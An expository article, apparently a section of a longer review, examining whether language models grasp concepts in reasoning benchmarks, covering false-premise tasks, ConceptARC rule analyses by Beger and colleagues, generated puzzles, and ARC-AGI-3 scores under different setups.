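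The way text is split into tokens is unlikely to explain the failures, because spaces separated the letters. The models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet when asked directly, so they at least partly understood the instructions. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked people's general ability to make analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require precise counting of positions, a known weakness of these models, and that GPT-4 could solve them when allowed to write and run programs. That would make the failure one of performance rather than competence. Both sides tested models now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about those of 2026. Asking models to explain their answers can provide further evidence, and researchers have done this by having models state the rules for visual puzzles.

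### False premises in longer tasks

An early mistake in a long task can affect every later step, whereas a mistake in a word problem spoils only one answer. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) divided 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 steps and reported how eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, performed with and without misleading information at one of the steps.

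False premises lowered GPT-5.6's accuracy by 31 percentage points, from 96.4%, and Claude Opus 5's by 17 points, from 89.1%, so the model with the higher original score was more easily misled. Altered data lowered accuracy by 34 to 53 points, depending on the model, but the share of steps that moved the task forward fell by less than 4 points. The models mostly kept working with the wrong data. When an error affected later steps, it lasted to the end in 82.9% of cases.

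Lyu and colleagues always graded answers against the original solution, so a model that accepted the altered data and calculated correctly still failed. This grading is reasonable if the data contradict something the model could have checked, but a person might trust such data too, and the study had no human participants. An answer counted as correct only if both the human assessment and Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, accepted it.

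### New theorems and old mistakes

In 2026 AI models also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and some of the proofs were confirmed using the proof-checking language Lean. The models could not have memorised these proofs, because the proofs did not yet exist. The claim that language models can only repeat reasoning steps from similar problems may have been true in 2024, but it is no longer plausible.

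Part of the contrast comes from comparing different models. Many of the failures above come from small or older systems, while the strongest models of early 2026 lost little on scrambled competition problems, apart from Claude's refusals. But strong models still do worse on some altered problems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describe templates for olympiad-level problems, similar to those for GSM8K. GPT-5.2 solved one triangle problem 100% of the time in its original wording and 60% after a rephrasing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another problem fell from 60% to 30% when the problem contained typing errors.

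Štefánik and colleagues present these as examples of how far accuracy can fall, not as averages. The round percentages suggest about ten attempts per version, in which case chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-5.2's about 9% of the time. Half the problems in their competition had never appeared on the internet. If the published and unpublished halves are equally hard, comparing models on them would test memorisation better than changing the numbers in known problems.

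A model that can prove theorems may also make mistakes on a robustness test, because it needs only one successful proof, while every answer counts on the test. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and a proof checker can discard the failures. If the same model answers school problems correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it still has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 problems.

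A theorem is also usually a precise statement without irrelevant details, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow. But in the scientific tasks, the models had to detect false premises without help.

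## Grid puzzles solved by unintended rules

It is hard to tell which method produced a correct answer to a word problem. This is easier with grid puzzles, because the solver has to discover a rule and researchers can ask the solver to describe it in words.

The AI researcher François Chollet published the best-known collection, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, each a pair of coloured grids showing a picture before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only the knowledge of objects, numbers and simple geometry that people have from a very early age.

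In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell made an easier collection, ConceptARC, which groups puzzles by concept. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, for 480 tasks in all. One puzzle about inside and outside might require deleting everything outside an outline, and another recolouring whatever is inside it. A solver who has the concept should be able to use it in both.

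### One puzzle, four rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. They compared the models' rules with rules that people had written for the 2023 study. In one puzzle, each grid contains several objects, and the solver has to remove the top and bottom ones.

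| Solver | Rule, shortened | Fits the demonstrations? | Uses the intended concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the objects by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Yes | No |
| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | No | No |

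The models received each grid as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. The numbering is arbitrary and is not visible in the coloured picture. Gemini used it to break ties between objects of the same size. Its rule worked on every demonstration but gave the wrong answer for the test grid.

A rule of this kind can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the middle one. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by number and return the second smallest. For a row such as 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If the row were 5, 2, 8, the middle colour would be 2, but Claude's rule would still give 5.

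Beger and colleagues sorted all the rules into three types. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits the demonstrations without using that concept, and a wrong rule does not fit the demonstrations.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks when given them as text, compared with 73% for people. The next table covers runs in which the models could also write and run Python programs, which made little difference to o3's score on text. The last four columns divide each solver's correct grids by the type of rule that came with them.

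| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers therefore came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Unintended rules account for most of the difference.

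The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91% of the human rules that could be classified were intended. More seriously, people saw pictures while the models received digits. People given digits might use the same numerical shortcuts, and Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested this.

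Many of the unintended rules used a measurable stand-in for the concept. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude had to identify the shape at the bottom of the pile. It chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A shape partly hidden by others has cells missing, so its density tends to be low. But a hollow frame on top of the pile would also have low density, so Claude's rule could pick the frame. In other puzzles, o3 wrote what amounted to a separate rule for each demonstration.

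The type of rule often changed between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, the type stayed the same in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of those tasks. Across its runs on text, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of all 480 tasks. An unintended rule on one occasion is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept, because the model may have the concept and fail to use it.

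A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases. This makes the rules useful evidence, though a model could still have found the answer another way and come up with the rule afterwards. Deciding whether a rule captures a concept also takes judgement. When four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on an average of about 85%.

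The team did not classify the rules of any newer models, but it ran a small test of whether GPT-5.2 depended on the digits, replacing each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The symbols preserve everything about the puzzle except the numerical order of the colours. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. The test did not rule out the possibility that the model just has more trouble reading grids of punctuation marks.

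### Correct rules with wrong grids

The models did far worse when they received the puzzles as images, the format people were given. Without Python, none of the three solved more than 7% of the tasks. With Python, o3 reached 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing programs to read the grid. But all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid.

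| Model, given images and Python | Correct grids | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Many of the failures came from misreading the picture. The models got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. The researchers found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' competence at finding the rules when the puzzles were given as text and understated it when they were given as images.

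People may also have found the right rule but drawn the grid incorrectly. The 2023 study did not collect rules for incorrect grids, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 14% to 40%.

### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen its puzzles in training. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore wrote a program that generates new ones. It combines a layout that places objects in the grid, a selector that picks some of them, and an action that changes the selected objects. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around and inside it. Selecting the red cells inside the rectangle and turning them green makes a puzzle about inside and outside. The same action makes a puzzle about above and below if the selector instead picks objects above a reference object.

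The researchers generated 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts and checked all 1,600 by hand. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. More test grids make it harder to succeed by luck. A solver guessing between two plausible answers for each grid has a 1 in 8 chance of getting three grids right and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten right.

They tested eight language models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.0%. Qwen3.5-27B did well on the concepts "center" (83%) and "above and below" (73%), but badly on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). The counting score may be low partly because the new puzzles show the count as coloured stripes drawn over the original grid. In the study by Beger and colleagues, o3 working from text had its largest lead over people on counting.

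Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. If every test grid had an independent 63.5% chance of success, it would have solved all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles. If it had applied the right rule perfectly on some puzzles and failed every grid on the rest, it would have solved all ten for about 63%. The actual 23% lies between these figures, so the model solved some puzzles reliably and others only for certain grids. An unintended rule would have that effect, but so would careless application of the right one, since a solver that knows the rule and draws each grid correctly 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

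At least one of the models solved all ten grids for 69% of the puzzles, so unsolvable puzzles are not the main explanation. The number of demonstrations seems to matter more. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations for these puzzles. It solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles when trained on three demonstrations per puzzle, and for 58% when trained on 24. Extra demonstrations eliminate some of the rules that fit the original three by accident, though more training data may also have helped in other ways. The study's main comparisons do not include people, so they cannot show how consistent a person would be over ten grids.

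#### How the models group the puzzles

Mondorf and colleagues also examined whether models represent related puzzles in similar ways. They recorded a model's internal state h just after it had read the three demonstrations, and averaged this over eight sets of demonstrations for each puzzle. For any way of labelling the puzzles, they then calculated

Pr[d(hᵢ, hⱼ) < d(hᵢ, hₖ)],

where d is the distance between two states, puzzle j has the same label as puzzle i, and puzzle k has a different one. A value of 50% means that the label has nothing to do with how the model arranges the puzzles.

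In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. By layer 39, puzzles were grouped most strongly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects (73.4%, compared with 64.5% for ConceptARC's own concepts). When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the value for operation was still 71.6%, so similar appearance alone did not explain the grouping.

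So the model represents something abstract that different puzzles share, but it arranges the puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by relations such as inside and outside. Mondorf and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, because they have not yet altered these internal states to see whether the model's answers change.

### Rapid progress on newer ARC tests

Scores on the newer ARC tests have risen very fast. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind as the original test, and the winner of its 2025 competition solved 24% of them. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner solved 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

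ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses small turn-based games instead of single puzzles. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. People solved all 135 games, and the score for each level compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline:

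score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level. No leading model reached 1% at launch.

By December the best scores were close to the maximum, but they depended heavily on the setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

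| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The scores for the last three models are the ones Faisal reports. Fable 5.2's is the highest on the standard setup.

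OpenAI itself measured the 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and argued that the official setup had put its model at a disadvantage by discarding its reasoning after every action. Chollet responded that software built for the test should not count, but general settings available to every customer may. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a concession. Using one setup for every model makes it easier to compare companies, but the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who do not forget the reasoning behind each move. The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra means that much of its shortfall on the standard setup came from lost information rather than an inability to work out the games.

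Claude Opus 4.6, guided by a program hand-written for particular games, scored 97.1% on a game the programmers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Training aimed at the format could account for some of the progress. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network, trained only on ARC data, that scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, yet scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is consistent with training on similar games, but one game is weak evidence.

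These scores measure success and efficiency, and nobody has classified the rules behind them as Beger and colleagues did for ConceptARC. Still, an accidental rule is less likely to work throughout a whole game than on a single test grid, because the player has to reuse what it has learned in later levels. Those levels count for more in the score because they demand a deeper understanding of the game.

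### A lack of understanding or a different concept?

Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as mismatched with the rules people would use, rather than as incorrect. The dispute is over what such a mismatch means.

One view is that the models have different concepts from people, rather than lacking concepts. Any small set of demonstrations fits many rules and doesn't determine which one is right. People settle on the rule that seems simplest to them, which depends on what they already know and how they see the grid. For a system that receives the grid as digits, sorting by number is also simple. On this view, the intended rule reflects human taste, and any failure can look like a shortcut to an observer who had another solution in mind.

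The opposing view is that a concept should carry over to new cases, and that the unintended rules often do not. The percentages that Beger and colleagues published make it possible to calculate how often each type of rule led to the correct grid on text:

| Model | Correct grid when the rule was intended | Correct grid when the rule was unintended |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
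| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

All these rules fitted the demonstrations, but the unintended ones failed on about half or more of the test grids. The comparison is arguably circular, because the answer key comes from the intended rule and an unintended rule is marked wrong whenever the two give different answers. The table shows that they often differ, but it doesn't show which rule is better.

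Renumbering the colours provides a check that does not rely on the answer key. Let π be a renumbering, such as one that swaps 2 and 5. It changes nothing about the puzzle except the arbitrary labels, so a rule f for finding the middle colour of a row x should satisfy

f(π(x)) = π(f(x)).

If x is 2, 5, 8, then π(x) is 5, 2, 8. The intended rule gives 5 for the original row and 2 for the renumbered one, as it should, while Claude's rule gives 5 both times. Claude's rule therefore depends on how the researchers happened to number the puzzle, and it is hard to defend as a concept of anything in the picture. GPT-5.2's lower scores with symbols suggest that some newer models also depend on the numbering.

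Other unintended rules are harder to dismiss. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Being connected to the edge is a good definition of being outside a closed outline, and for single cells the rule works whatever the outline's position or shape. It works less well for larger objects. If a solid three-by-three block of magenta cells lay outside the outline, the rule would delete the eight outer cells but leave the middle one, which touches no black. Someone who thought of the block as one object would not make this mistake. Gemini has a usable idea of outside here but seems to apply it to cells instead of objects. The wording of the rules also suggests this, since words for shapes, lines and other objects were more common in people's rules, and words for cells, rows and values were more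 common in the models' rules.

A rule can also be unlike anything most people would think of and still be completely general. During its ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. A reflection in a vertical line at column c, for example, moves a cell from column x to column

x′ = 2c − x.

This works for objects of any size or colour. GPT-6 Astra also wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and ARC Prize reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If concepts had to take the form people ordinarily use, we could not credit either model with the understanding it clearly used.

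Beger and colleagues accept that reasoning unlike a person's can be valuable, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But they think people who work with a system need to understand its explanations and predict how it will generalise. That is a good reason to want a machine to have human concepts, but whether it has concepts at all is a separate question.

If a concept is whatever picks out the same thing across contexts, it does not have to be one that humans use. The reflection equation meets this definition, but the rule about colour numbers does not, and Gemini's idea of "outside" meets it only when the objects are small enough. An unintended rule alone therefore does not show a lack of understanding, but many of the rules that the 2025 models gave were too narrow to count as a different concept. It is not known how many of the correct answers from the leading models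 of late 2026 rely on rules that narrow.
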